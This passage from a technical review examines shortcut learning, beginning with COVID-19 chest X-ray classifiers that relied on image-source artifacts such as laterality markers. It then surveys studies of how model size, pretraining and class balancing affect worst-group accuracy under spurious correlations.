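The small models that did well under reweighting had some exceptions to learn from, such as the blond men in CelebA. A medical dataset may contain no exceptions if all images of patients with a disease come from one source and all images of patients without it come from another. DeGrave and colleagues compared simpler and more complex models on such data in a 2020 preprint, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. They mainly wanted to know whether recent COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays recognized the disease or something else. They compared model capacities as one of several checks on other explanations for their results.

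### Datasets in which the source predicts the label

Early in the pandemic, many developers took positive images from GitHub-COVID, a collection of X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and negative images from an unrelated hospital archive. DeGrave and colleagues built a similar dataset, Dataset I. Its negative images come from ChestX-ray14, an archive from the hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

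Their Dataset II uses sources that seem more alike. Both repositories come from the Valencia region of Spain, and the same research team published them. However, the negative images (PadChest) are from a single hospital, while the positive images (BIMCV-COVID-19+) are from several hospitals and a different period. The last column of the table gives the share of AP views, in which the X-rays pass through the patient from front to back.

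| Dataset | Repository | Images | Patients | COVID-19 positive | AP views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 30,805 | 0 | 40.0% |
| I | GitHub-COVID | 408 | 262 | 312 | 26.0% |
| II | PadChest | 96,270 | 63,939 | 0 | 4.7% |
| II | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | 1,596 | 1,015 | 1,596 | 58.1% |

An image's source predicts its label perfectly in Dataset II and almost perfectly in Dataset I. The preprint describes GitHub-COVID as the source of Dataset I's positive images, but the supplement counts only 312 of its 408 images as positive. A classifier that labelled every GitHub-COVID image positive and every NIH image negative would be wrong on the other 96 and right on 99.9% of the dataset.

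Joseph Janizek, one of the study's lead authors, calls this situation worst-case confounding in an article from the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021). Any consistent difference between the repositories becomes a spurious feature, whether in the scanner, the lettering on the image or the way patients stand. It can predict the label better than visible signs of disease do, because some infected patients have normal-looking X-rays.

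Perfect confounding also makes some of the usual remedies ineffective. Unsupervised domain adaptation, for example, trains a network to use features that do not reveal an image's source. If the source always determines the label, removing all information about the source also removes all information about the label.

### The main network on images from new hospitals

The main model was a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers replaced its 1,000 outputs with 15, one for COVID-19 and one for each of the 14 findings recorded in ChestX-ray14, and fine-tuned all its weights on X-rays with ordinary training. Each run lasted 30 passes through the data, and they kept the version that detected COVID-19 best on validation images. Those images came from the same dataset as the training images, so selecting a version this way could not filter out shortcuts based on image source.

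The performance measure was AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a model could reach 99.7% on Dataset I by labelling every image negative.

After training on Dataset I, DeGrave and colleagues got an average AUC of 0.992 on new images from Dataset I (the internal test) and 0.76 on images from Dataset II (the external test). When they trained on Dataset II instead, they got an internal AUC of 0.995 and an external AUC of 0.70. They describe the first drop as a loss of half the model's performance, which is about right when measured from the chance level of 0.5. They had expected Dataset II to leave less room for shortcuts because its sources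 were more similar, but training on it produced a larger generalization gap.

### The same test with two simpler models

To test whether lower capacity would help, DeGrave and colleagues repeated the experiment with AlexNet, trained from random initial weights, and with logistic regression on 1,024 frozen features from a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet but not on X-rays. Both models used the same learning rates, $L_2$ penalty, batch size and stopping rule as the main network.

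The main text reports only that the generalization gap did not improve, but a supplementary figure gives the AUCs. In the table below, the AUCs are matched to models on the assumption that the figure's rows follow the order of its caption, which describes logistic regression before AlexNet. The last column, calculated from the AUCs, gives the share of above-chance performance that each model lost.

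| Model | Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 | 47% |
| Logistic regression | Dataset I | 0.93 | 0.70 | 53% |
| AlexNet | Dataset I | 0.75 | 0.57 | 72% |
| DenseNet-121 | Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 | 60% |
| Logistic regression | Dataset II | 0.92 | 0.49 | All |
| AlexNet | Dataset II | 0.92 | 0.58 | 81% |

Both simpler models did worse than DenseNet-121 on external images, whichever dataset they were trained on. AlexNet had a slightly smaller gap between internal and external AUC on Dataset I (0.18 compared with 0.23), but its internal AUC was only 0.75, which left less room for a drop. After training on Dataset I, logistic regression had an external AUC 0.06 lower than DenseNet-121's, and the standard deviation across the five runs was 0.04 for each model. After training on Dataset II, its external performance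 was no better than chance.

A model with an external AUC of about 0.5 may still have learned something, because a spurious feature can change direction between datasets. For example, a classifier that called every AP view positive would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.581 − 0.047)/2 = 0.77 on Dataset II. The same classifier would have an AUC of about 0.43 on Dataset I, where AP views are more common in the negative repository. A model that combined this feature with some real signs of disease could score near 0.5. The study doesn't show whether the logistic regression did this.

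### Evidence that the main network used shortcuts

A drop in AUC is indirect evidence, so the researchers also examined what their networks responded to. They began with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. Their method, Expected Gradients, gives pixel $i$ of image $x$ the score

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

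where $f$ is the model's output, $x'$ is a random COVID-19-negative training image and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In words: blend the image with a negative one, measure how strongly the output responds to the pixel, multiply by the difference between the two images at that pixel, and average over many blends.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted laterality markers (letters that label the patient's left or right side) and arrows that occur only in GitHub-COVID images. They also highlighted the image edges and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19.

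The second method used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. One network edits the images, another is trained to distinguish edited images from real ones, and a penalty requires that editing an image one way and then back restores the original. The edits made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which is a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

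The classifiers mostly assigned the edited images to the opposite class. Their AUC against the original labels fell from about 0.99 to 0.14 on Dataset I and 0.11 on Dataset II. The edits therefore changed most of what the classifiers used, but this result can't show how much the lungs and markers each contributed, because the edits altered both together.

Manual edits could separate the two. The researchers swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray without changing the lungs. In another negative X-ray, they copied the shoulder region to the top corners, where the shoulders tend to be in positive images. They measured the effect in log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$ for a predicted probability $p$ of COVID-19. The probabilities in the table are converted from these values.

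| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image with marker from negative image | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative image with marker from positive image | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Negative image with shoulders at top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

Exchanging the markers lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63 and raised the negative image's by 13.85. For the shoulders, the preprint reports a change of +6.57, although the two outputs it lists differ by 6.47. As a control, the researchers altered 1,000 random patches of the same size, and none lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did. For each of the two edits to negative images, the reported p-value of 0.005 implies that only four of the 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

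The new marker alone raised one patient's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost one half. When the researchers exchanged two markers that the saliency maps had not highlighted, however, the log odds changed by less than 0.1.

These manual tests used only a few X-rays, so they show that the network could rely on markers and posture but not how often it did. The study describes the tests only for its main networks. For AlexNet and the logistic regression, it reports training curves and AUCs, and the only evidence that they used shortcuts is the generalization gap.

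### What changed besides capacity

AlexNet is shallower than DenseNet-121 but has many more parameters. *An Interpretation Architecture for Deep Learning Models* (Wan, Zhou and Zhang, 2021) gives the total as 60 million. Cutting the output layer from 1,000 units to 15 leaves about 56 million, compared with 7 million for DenseNet-121. The "lower-capacity" network therefore had about eight times as many trainable parameters as DenseNet-121.

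This matters for the memorization argument, which depends on whether a model can fit exceptions individually. Dataset I has about 250 positive training images, and there is no obvious reason why a network with 56 million parameters should be less able to memorize them than one with 7 million. AlexNet has few layers, which might limit the features it can compute, but according to the opposite argument, that limit should make shortcuts more likely.

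DenseNet-121 started from ImageNet weights and AlexNet from random ones, so the two models differed in pretraining as well as architecture. DeGrave and colleagues describe pretraining as a way to keep a network from overfitting to features specific to the medical data, so AlexNet lacked a possible safeguard. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, found that a simple transfer learning method raised the AUC for heart failure from 0.66 to 0.84 when the training images came disproportionately from older patients. Starting weights may therefore affect reliance on shortcuts even when the architecture stays the same.

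Two other studies suggest that AlexNet's low internal AUC on Dataset I was not due to its architecture alone. In *Comparing different deep learning architectures for classification of chest radiographs*, Bressem, Adams and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on a different collection that included COVID-19 images. AlexNet's overall AUC was 0.98, and DenseNet-121's was 0.997. DeGrave and colleagues cite this study as evidence that architecture makes little difference. But only 15 of the test images showed COVID-19, and the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the study provides no evidence about the generalization gap.

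Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether AlexNet could recognize the source of an image. They blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which hid most of the lungs, and fine-tuned the network to identify the repository. It distinguished NIH images from GitHub-COVID images with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93. Dataset I combines these two repositories, so AlexNet could use the source as a shortcut there. The lower AUC of 0.75 in the later study may be due to the random starting weights or to the much smaller share of positive images in training.

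Maguolo and Nanni also trained AlexNet to separate GitHub-COVID from two other repositories, again with the lungs hidden, and tested it with negative images from a third. The AUC was between 0.36 and 0.68. This shallow network had learned differences between particular repositories, which helped little when the negative images came from another one.

The logistic regression, which has 15,375 trained parameters for all 15 outputs, is a cleaner comparison because its features come from the same ImageNet network that DenseNet-121 started from. The main difference is that DenseNet-121 could adapt its features to X-rays. Freezing the features lowered the internal AUC but didn't improve external performance. The ImageNet features probably already contained enough information about lettering, borders and contrast for a linear classifier to distinguish the repositories.

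### Other influences on the generalization gap

The gap between internal and external AUC can overstate the use of shortcuts. One possible reason is that the labels mean different things in the two datasets. GitHub-COVID images come largely from publications, which tend to show visible disease, whereas BIMCV takes its labels from laboratory tests and includes patients whose X-rays may look normal.

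DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting BIMCV images as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. For networks trained on Dataset II, the external AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.74 and the internal AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.973. The gap between the two shrank by about a fifth, which is within the variation between runs.

They also trained DenseNet-121 to predict only COVID-19, not the other 14 findings. Its external AUC was 0.74 after training on Dataset I and 0.62 after training on Dataset II, so the additional outputs did not cause the gap either.

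The gap can also understate reliance on shortcuts, because some shortcuts work in both datasets. The researchers trained separate networks to recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray view, which had AUCs of at least 0.949 on both internal and external images. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both datasets, a detector could use sex as a shortcut without losing performance on the external test. Differences in patient positioning also carried over between datasets. For these reasons, DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of their networks' performance to real signs of disease.

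Differences in model capacity also make the results harder to interpret. AlexNet's external AUC of 0.57 after training on Dataset I could mean that it relied more on shortcuts than DenseNet-121 did, or that it was worse at recognizing both the disease and the shortcuts. Its internal AUC of 0.75 makes the second explanation plausible. On Waterbirds, researchers can distinguish these cases by comparing errors on majority and minority groups, but they can't do this within Dataset II because it has no minority groups.

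### No exceptions to reweight

DeGrave and colleagues used ordinary training to reproduce the methods of recent COVID-19 detectors. They suggest that their result differs from that of Sagawa and colleagues because the earlier study focused on reweighting. This explanation is reasonable, since small models had no advantage on CelebA or Waterbirds under ordinary training either.

A more basic obstacle is that Dataset II has no images in the minority groups (positive PadChest images and negative BIMCV images), so there is nothing to upweight. A model that classifies images by source makes no errors on the training data, so its loss can be close to zero whatever weights the two remaining groups receive. Subsampling to four equal groups would leave no images.

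Dataset I differs slightly because the supplement does not count 96 of its GitHub-COVID images as positive. Reweighting could give each of these images a weight of about 1,200, which would heavily penalize a model that called every GitHub-COVID image positive. The model would then need to distinguish positive from negative images within GitHub-COVID. It could still use the source to classify every NIH image as negative, because no NIH image is positive. The study does not report trying this kind of reweighting.

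The memorization argument gives no reason to expect small models to do better here. In Dataset II, a model that uses the source has nothing to memorize, whereas a model that relies on signs of disease would have to memorize any infected patients whose X-rays look normal. Classifying by source is therefore the better rule for both large and small models, provided they can detect the source.

The COVID-19 experiment is therefore compatible with the results on CelebA and Waterbirds, but it is evidence against the broader claim that lower capacity prevents shortcut learning whatever the data and training objective. Janizek makes a similar point about remedies in general in the Allen School article, saying that techniques that reduce the influence of weaker associations do not work when the association between source and disease is perfect.

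### Five architectures trained to detect only a shortcut

A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023), varied the architecture more widely, on data where the shortcut was the only thing to learn. It examined whether COVID-19 datasets contain differences in image sharpness or contrast that a model could exploit. Sharpness and contrast depend on the X-ray equipment and its settings and, unlike a laterality marker, can't be cropped out.

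The researchers took 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings, divided them at random into two equal classes, and changed either the sharpness or the contrast of one class. The classes did not differ in disease, so a network could separate them only by the altered property. They call a network trained this way a shortcut detective.

Each detective model was trained with one of five architectures: DenseNet-121 (8 million parameters), EfficientNet (54 million), Swin Transformer (88 million), ConvNeXt (89 million) or VGG-16 (138 million). Each then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital system. The positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and the same months, so they should not have differed systematically in sharpness or contrast.

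On the unaltered Henry Ford images, the detective models had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56, close to chance. When Zhang and colleagues applied the sharpness or contrast alteration to the positive images, every architecture had an AUC of 1.00. When they applied it to the negative images instead, every AUC was 0.00, meaning the models ranked every altered image above every unaltered one.

All five networks could use sharpness and contrast as shortcuts, even though the largest had seventeen times as many parameters as the smallest. The smallest, DenseNet-121, was the high-capacity model in the earlier study. However, the experiment doesn't show which networks would rely more on these shortcuts than on signs of disease if both were available, and it includes no network small enough to test whether very low capacity would prevent their use.

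Zhang and colleagues also applied the DenseNet-121 detectives to other collections. On COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, the sharpness detective separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective with an AUC of 0.81, although neither had learned anything about COVID-19. On three collections curated by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these was a BIMCV collection with both positive and negative images from the same group of hospitals. The confounding in DeGrave and colleagues' Dataset II came from pairing positive BIMCV images with negative images from another repository.

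The researchers also trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images, two datasets of similar size. The COVIDx model had an AUC of 1.00 on internal images but 0.57 to 0.61 on the three medically curated collections. The Henry Ford model had an AUC of 0.78 on internal images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same three collections. Training on images from the same hospitals and period almost eliminated the generalization gap, whereas using AlexNet or logistic regression on confounded data had not.

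## Larger and smaller networks under ordinary training

AlexNet and DenseNet-121 differ in depth, number of parameters and starting weights, so the X-ray results can't isolate the effect of size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied size within one family of networks at a time. They used datasets that contain some exceptions to the spurious correlation. They trained every model in the ordinary way because they wanted to know what happens when nobody knows the groups.

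### Depth and width within one family

The image models included ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and versions of ResNet18 with a quarter, half or three quarters of the usual width. The others were VGG networks (an older design that extends AlexNet) of four depths and MobileNets (compact networks for phones and similar devices) of several widths. For text, the researchers varied the depth and width of BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. They fine-tuned pretrained versions of all these models and also trained ResNets and BERT models from random weights.

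Three of the four tasks were Waterbirds, hair colour in CelebA and MultiNLI. The fourth was predicting whether a person in a CelebA photograph is wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Its smallest group is people who wear earrings but no lipstick (4,516 of 162,770). Pham and colleagues trained each model until its training accuracy was at or near 100%, and averaged the worst-group error over the last ten passes through the data.

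| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour | CelebA lipstick | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Error fell with size | No clear change | No clear change | Error fell with size |
| Random | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Larger models did not do clearly worse on any task. The largest reported gain was on Waterbirds, where a pretrained ResNet152 had a worst-group error "approximately 18.39%" lower than a pretrained ResNet18's. Pham and colleagues do not specify whether this figure is in percentage points or is a share of ResNet18's error. If ResNet18's error were 50%, ResNet152's would be about 32% on the first reading and 41% on the second.

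Training settings can matter at least as much as network size. Idrissi and colleagues tuned the settings with group labels and got a far lower worst-group error on Waterbirds than Sagawa and colleagues did with the same ResNet-50 architecture. Pham and colleagues used the same settings for every network size within a series, and these may have suited some sizes better than others.

### Why the reweighting result still stands

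These results are consistent with the finding that small models have the lowest worst-group error, because that finding held only under reweighting. Pham and colleagues point this out, and note that Sagawa and colleagues also found high worst-group error at every model size under ordinary training.

The two studies also cover different ranges of model size. Sagawa and colleagues compared models that could fit the training data with models that could not. Pham and colleagues trained their models to near-perfect training accuracy, and even ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters for the 4,795 images in Waterbirds. Most of their comparisons are between an overparameterized model and a still larger one, so they provide little evidence about models too small to memorize the training data.

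As a check, they repeated the earlier experiments with ten-layer networks and random projections, using only ordinary training. For the larger models, the worst-group error was close to 50% on both CelebA hair colour and Waterbirds. The error fell slightly as model size increased, then levelled off, so the smallest models had no advantage under ordinary training either.

### Size and better features

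The gains on Waterbirds and MultiNLI need a separate explanation because they appeared only in pretrained models. A pretrained ResNet152 is larger than a pretrained ResNet18, but it also starts with better features because it learned more from ImageNet. Fine-tuning both networks on Waterbirds therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from size and how much from better features.

The networks trained from scratch had the same range of sizes but no pretrained features, and adding layers did not lower their worst-group error. This is only a partial check, because Waterbirds is a small dataset for training a deep network from scratch. All of these networks may have learned features too poor for an advantage of size to appear.

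The random-projection experiment is a better test because every model receives the same frozen features and only the number of projections changes. Worst-group error on Waterbirds stayed around 50% above 1,000 projections, so adding capacity alone brought no further gain. This suggests that most of the improvement in the pretrained ResNets came from their features.

Better features did not help on CelebA, possibly because even the smallest pretrained network can recognize hair colour well. The main difficulty would then be the small number of blond men in the training set, which a larger network does not change.

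Pham and colleagues interpret their results to mean that larger pretrained models are often less susceptible to spurious correlations. However, lower error in the worst group does not establish this without a comparison with the majority groups. The MultiNLI result is even weaker evidence, because Bell and colleagues found that the spurious correlation accounts for little of that dataset's difficulty.

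Pham and colleagues advise using larger pretrained models when group labels are unavailable. When labels are available, they recommend group DRO, which generally gave lower worst-group error than ordinary training at any size.

### A theory of minority error in regression

Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, looked for a mathematical explanation of these results. They analysed regression, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. Their data contain a minority group (group 0) and a majority group (group 1), which makes up a share $\pi$ of the training examples. The inputs $x$ have $d$ coordinates and the same distribution in both groups, but the groups follow different rules:

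$$y=\beta_g\cdot x+\varepsilon,\qquad g\in\{0,1\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise of variance $\tau^2$. The model is a random feature regression,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_j\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. This is a two-layer network in which the first-layer weights $\theta_j$ are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the $a_j$. Its size is $N$, the number of random features. Training minimizes the average squared error with no correction for groups. If $N$ exceeds the number of training examples $n$, many solutions fit the data exactly, and the analysis takes the one with the smallest norm.

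The minority risk $R_0$ is the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and the correct minority value $\beta_0\cdot x$. Maity and colleagues calculated its limit as $N$, $n$ and $d$ grow in fixed proportion. With $\delta=\beta_1-\beta_0$ for the difference between the two rules, the expected risk approaches

$$\|\beta_0\|^2\,\mathcal B+\tau^2\,\mathcal V+\|\delta\|^2\,\mathcal M_1+(\beta_0\cdot\delta)\,\mathcal M_2 .$$

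The terms with $\mathcal B$ and $\mathcal V$ are the bias and variance that would remain if everyone followed the minority's rule, and they come from earlier work on a single group. The terms with $\mathcal M_1$ and $\mathcal M_2$ are new and measure how the majority's examples change the predictions for the minority. All four coefficients depend on $N/d$ and $n/d$, and the two new ones also depend on $\pi$.

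The theorem gives this limit but does not prove how it changes with size, so the researchers plotted the formula for several majority shares and angles between $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. Once $N$ exceeded $n$, the minority risk generally fell or stayed level as $N$ increased. The preprint's abstract summarizes this as overparameterization always improving minority performance. In the journal version, which has the same title, Roy, Maity and colleagues (2025) claim more cautiously that it "either improves or does not harm" minority performance, and add the condition that the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere.

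Minority risk can fall and still be high. Both groups have the same inputs, so $x$ carries no information about which rule applies. With unlimited data, the best linear predictor for the whole population uses the average rule $\pi\beta_1+(1-\pi)\beta_0$, and its minority risk is $\pi^2\|\delta\|^2$. If the two rules have length 1 and point in opposite directions, and the majority share is 80%, this risk is $0.64\times 4=2.56$, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts zero.

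The same formula covers subsampling if $\pi$ becomes 1/2 and the number of examples shrinks to $2(1-\pi)n$, which is 40% of the data when the majority share is 80%. Subsampling had lower minority risk than ordinary training when the rules differed strongly. When they were similar, it helped little and could do slightly worse, because it discarded useful examples. Maity and colleagues warn against treating a larger model as a substitute for subsampling or group DRO.

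### Why plain linear regression behaves differently

The researchers first tried ordinary linear regression, $f(x)=a\cdot x$, and got a different result. The simplest case is the one where both groups follow the same rule. If $\gamma=d/n$ is greater than 1, the minority risk approaches

$$\|\beta_0\|^2\left(1-\frac1\gamma\right)+\frac{\tau^2}{\gamma-1}.$$

The first term is the part of the rule that the model misses. With $n$ examples, the smallest-norm solution can only use the $n$ directions that the training inputs span, so it captures a share $n/d$ of the rule. This share shrinks as $d$ grows. The second term is the error from noise, which shrinks as $d$ grows because the model spreads the noise over more weights.

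The overall trend depends on which term is larger. The table applies the formula to a strong signal ($\|\beta_0\|^2=10$) and a weak one ($\|\beta_0\|^2=1$), both with a noise variance of 1.

| Inputs per training example ($\gamma$) | Risk with strong signal | Risk with weak signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 8.25 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 9.11 | 1.01 |

When the signal is strong, a larger linear model does worse because it misses more of the rule. This happens because a linear model has one weight per input coordinate, so it can grow only if the problem gains dimensions. Both groups follow the same rule here, so the effect is unrelated to minority groups. In the random feature model, $N$ can grow while $d$ stays the same.

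That is a good reason to prefer the random feature model as a stand-in for neural networks. But Maity and colleagues also write that they found the linear result unsatisfactory because it did not match Pham and colleagues' experiments. They chose a model that would agree better with those experiments, so the agreement is not independent support.

A more serious limitation is that those experiments use only classification tasks. When Maity and colleagues simulated a classification version of their model, larger size reduced the minority error if the angle between the two rules was acute and increased it if the angle was obtuse. Waterbirds roughly illustrates this. Bird and background both point to the correct label in the majority groups, but the background points to the wrong one in the minority groups. If the bird has weight $c$ and the background weight $s$, the rules are $(c,s)$ for the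 majority and $(c,-s)$ for the minority, and the angle between them is obtuse when $s>c$. On this reading, larger size would increase the minority error when the background is the stronger signal, which resembles the condition Sagawa and colleagues found in their simulation with reweighting.

### Class balancing

LaBonte and colleagues found that correcting for unequal class sizes changes the effect of scale. Pham and colleagues did not make this correction, and the regression theory does not include it. On CelebA, balancing the classes by discarding non-blond images raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9% of the data but does not change their share of blond people.

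The researchers fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a recent image network, with 3.4 to 88 million parameters, and five sizes of BERT, with 4.4 to 109 million. They used four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the model must classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious feature is a mention of an identity such as a religion or gender. The dataset has almost eight non-toxic comments for every toxic one. The researchers trained each model without early stopping.

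With suitable class balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted all the training data and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed level or fell as model size increased, with the most severe decline on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose with size in both cases, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the difference.

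The suitable method depends on the dataset. Discarding examples from the larger class worked best on CelebA. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, discarding only some of them and then sampling the smaller class more often worked best. LaBonte and colleagues selected these methods by worst-group accuracy on validation data, but selecting by accuracy on the worse class, which requires no group labels, led to the same choices.

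Worst-group accuracy did not change consistently beyond the point where a model fits all its training data. It continued to improve well beyond that point on Waterbirds and CelebA, but fell slightly on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, larger BERT models did much better, although none fitted all the training data. The classes in MultiNLI are already equal in size, which may be why Pham and colleagues saw an improvement there without any balancing.

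LaBonte and colleagues also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with class balancing. On Waterbirds, increasing model size then helped much more, whether they trained the whole network or only the last layer. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size, but larger ResNets still did no better than smaller ones. Larger ConvNeXt models did outperform smaller ones on CelebA, so the effect of size also depends on the architecture.

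This result may differ from the harm from size that Sagawa and colleagues found because the two studies trained their models differently, even though both gave some minority examples more influence. Sagawa and colleagues trained small networks from scratch or fitted classifiers to frozen features, whereas LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, whose features improve with size. LaBonte and colleagues do not expect their results to apply to data without any minority examples, such as the X-ray datasets in which the source determines the label.

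### Size and training data in vision-language models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) separates the effects of size and pretraining data in much larger models. It tested 194 public vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. These models learn from captioned images to give matching pictures and texts similar representations. They classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair" and choosing the closest match. The researchers did no further training, so any spurious correlations came from the pretraining data.

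They measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars contains composite pictures of city and country cars with two spurious features, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow. The table gives rank correlations (1 means that the models rank in the same order on two measures, and 0 means no relation), then the results of 26 comparisons between models that differ only in size.

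| Measure | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with larger size, in points | +2.63 | −0.56 | −4.22 |
| Comparisons in which the larger model did better | 25 | 10 | 12 |

Among all 194 models, larger ones tended to do better on the worst group of CelebA. This advantage disappeared when the training data, model family and image settings stayed the same, so the correlation probably reflects other differences, such as more or better training data. Larger models still recognized ImageNet objects more accurately in 25 of the 26 comparisons, so better general recognition did not ensure better accuracy on the worst group.

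The average drop on UrbanCars is weaker evidence of harm from size than it appears. The 26 comparisons overlap, because a series of four models yields six pairs, and the results vary widely. In one such series, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from the smallest model to the largest. The average change was −14.9 points in the nine comparisons involving models trained on WebLI, Google's collection of images and captions, and +1.5 points in the other 17. Size had no reliable effect on UrbanCars, and whether larger models did better or worse seems to depend on the model family and its training data.

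Larger models tended to be more accurate mainly where the spurious features were helpful. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 on pictures where both the background and the object matched the car, but only 0.16 on pictures where both conflicted with it. The amount of training data had almost the same correlation with accuracy in both groups (0.53 and 0.54).

Sarridis and colleagues also report an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on UrbanCars for models trained on a curated dataset of about two billion images, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the gap to curation alone, but the two sets of models also differ in architecture. The correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19 with a different set of prompts.

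### Language models up to 405 billion parameters

Recent experiments on language models have not found a consistent benefit from size either. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of the open language model OLMo 2 on facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own sentence structure. The researchers then tested the models on the same types of facts, using the sentence structures of other types.

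| Parameters | Accuracy with usual structure | Accuracy with another type's structure | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 51 |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 41 |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 54 |

The largest model had the largest drop. When the researchers kept the usual sentence structure but replaced key words with their opposites, which should have made the original answer wrong, all three models still gave that answer at least 90% of the time. Larger models did better on paraphrases of the usual sentences (84% for the largest and 53% for the smallest), so size improved one kind of generalization without removing the reliance on sentence structure. As in the X-ray data, the training set had no examples in which this shortcut gave the wrong answer.

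In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) included weaker correlations. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a spurious pattern, such as a date in every correct answer. Larger models may have been more robust overall, but the researchers call this result inconclusive.

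The largest models in these comparisons are the Tülu 3 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and share the same fine-tuning data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines accidental correlations in that data, including one that led the models to give shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian. All three models learned these correlations. The smallest overfitted to them most consistently, but there was no clear trend by size.

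## Controlled tasks where the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature

In artificial tasks, researchers can choose how hard each feature is to learn, which they could not do in the experiments that compared model sizes on photographs, X-rays and text. Larger models do better on some of these artificial tasks and smaller models do better on others, depending largely on why the core feature is hard to use.

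### Simplicity bias in the Dominoes images

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies simplicity bias using pairs of small images joined like the two halves of a domino. One class combines a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other combines a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. The digit serves as the spurious feature and the photograph as the core feature, although both indicate the correct label in every training image.

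The digits are much easier to classify than the photographs. Linear classifiers reached 99.9% accuracy on the digits alone but only 68.9% on the photographs alone. A deep network, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% on the photographs.

The researchers trained four networks on the joined images, including the compact MobileNetV2 and the larger ResNet-50. They then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the photographs left the area under the precision-recall curve at 1.00, while replacing the digits lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.54, about the level of guessing between two equally common classes. The networks used only the digit, although GoogLeNet's result shows that it had enough capacity to use the photograph.

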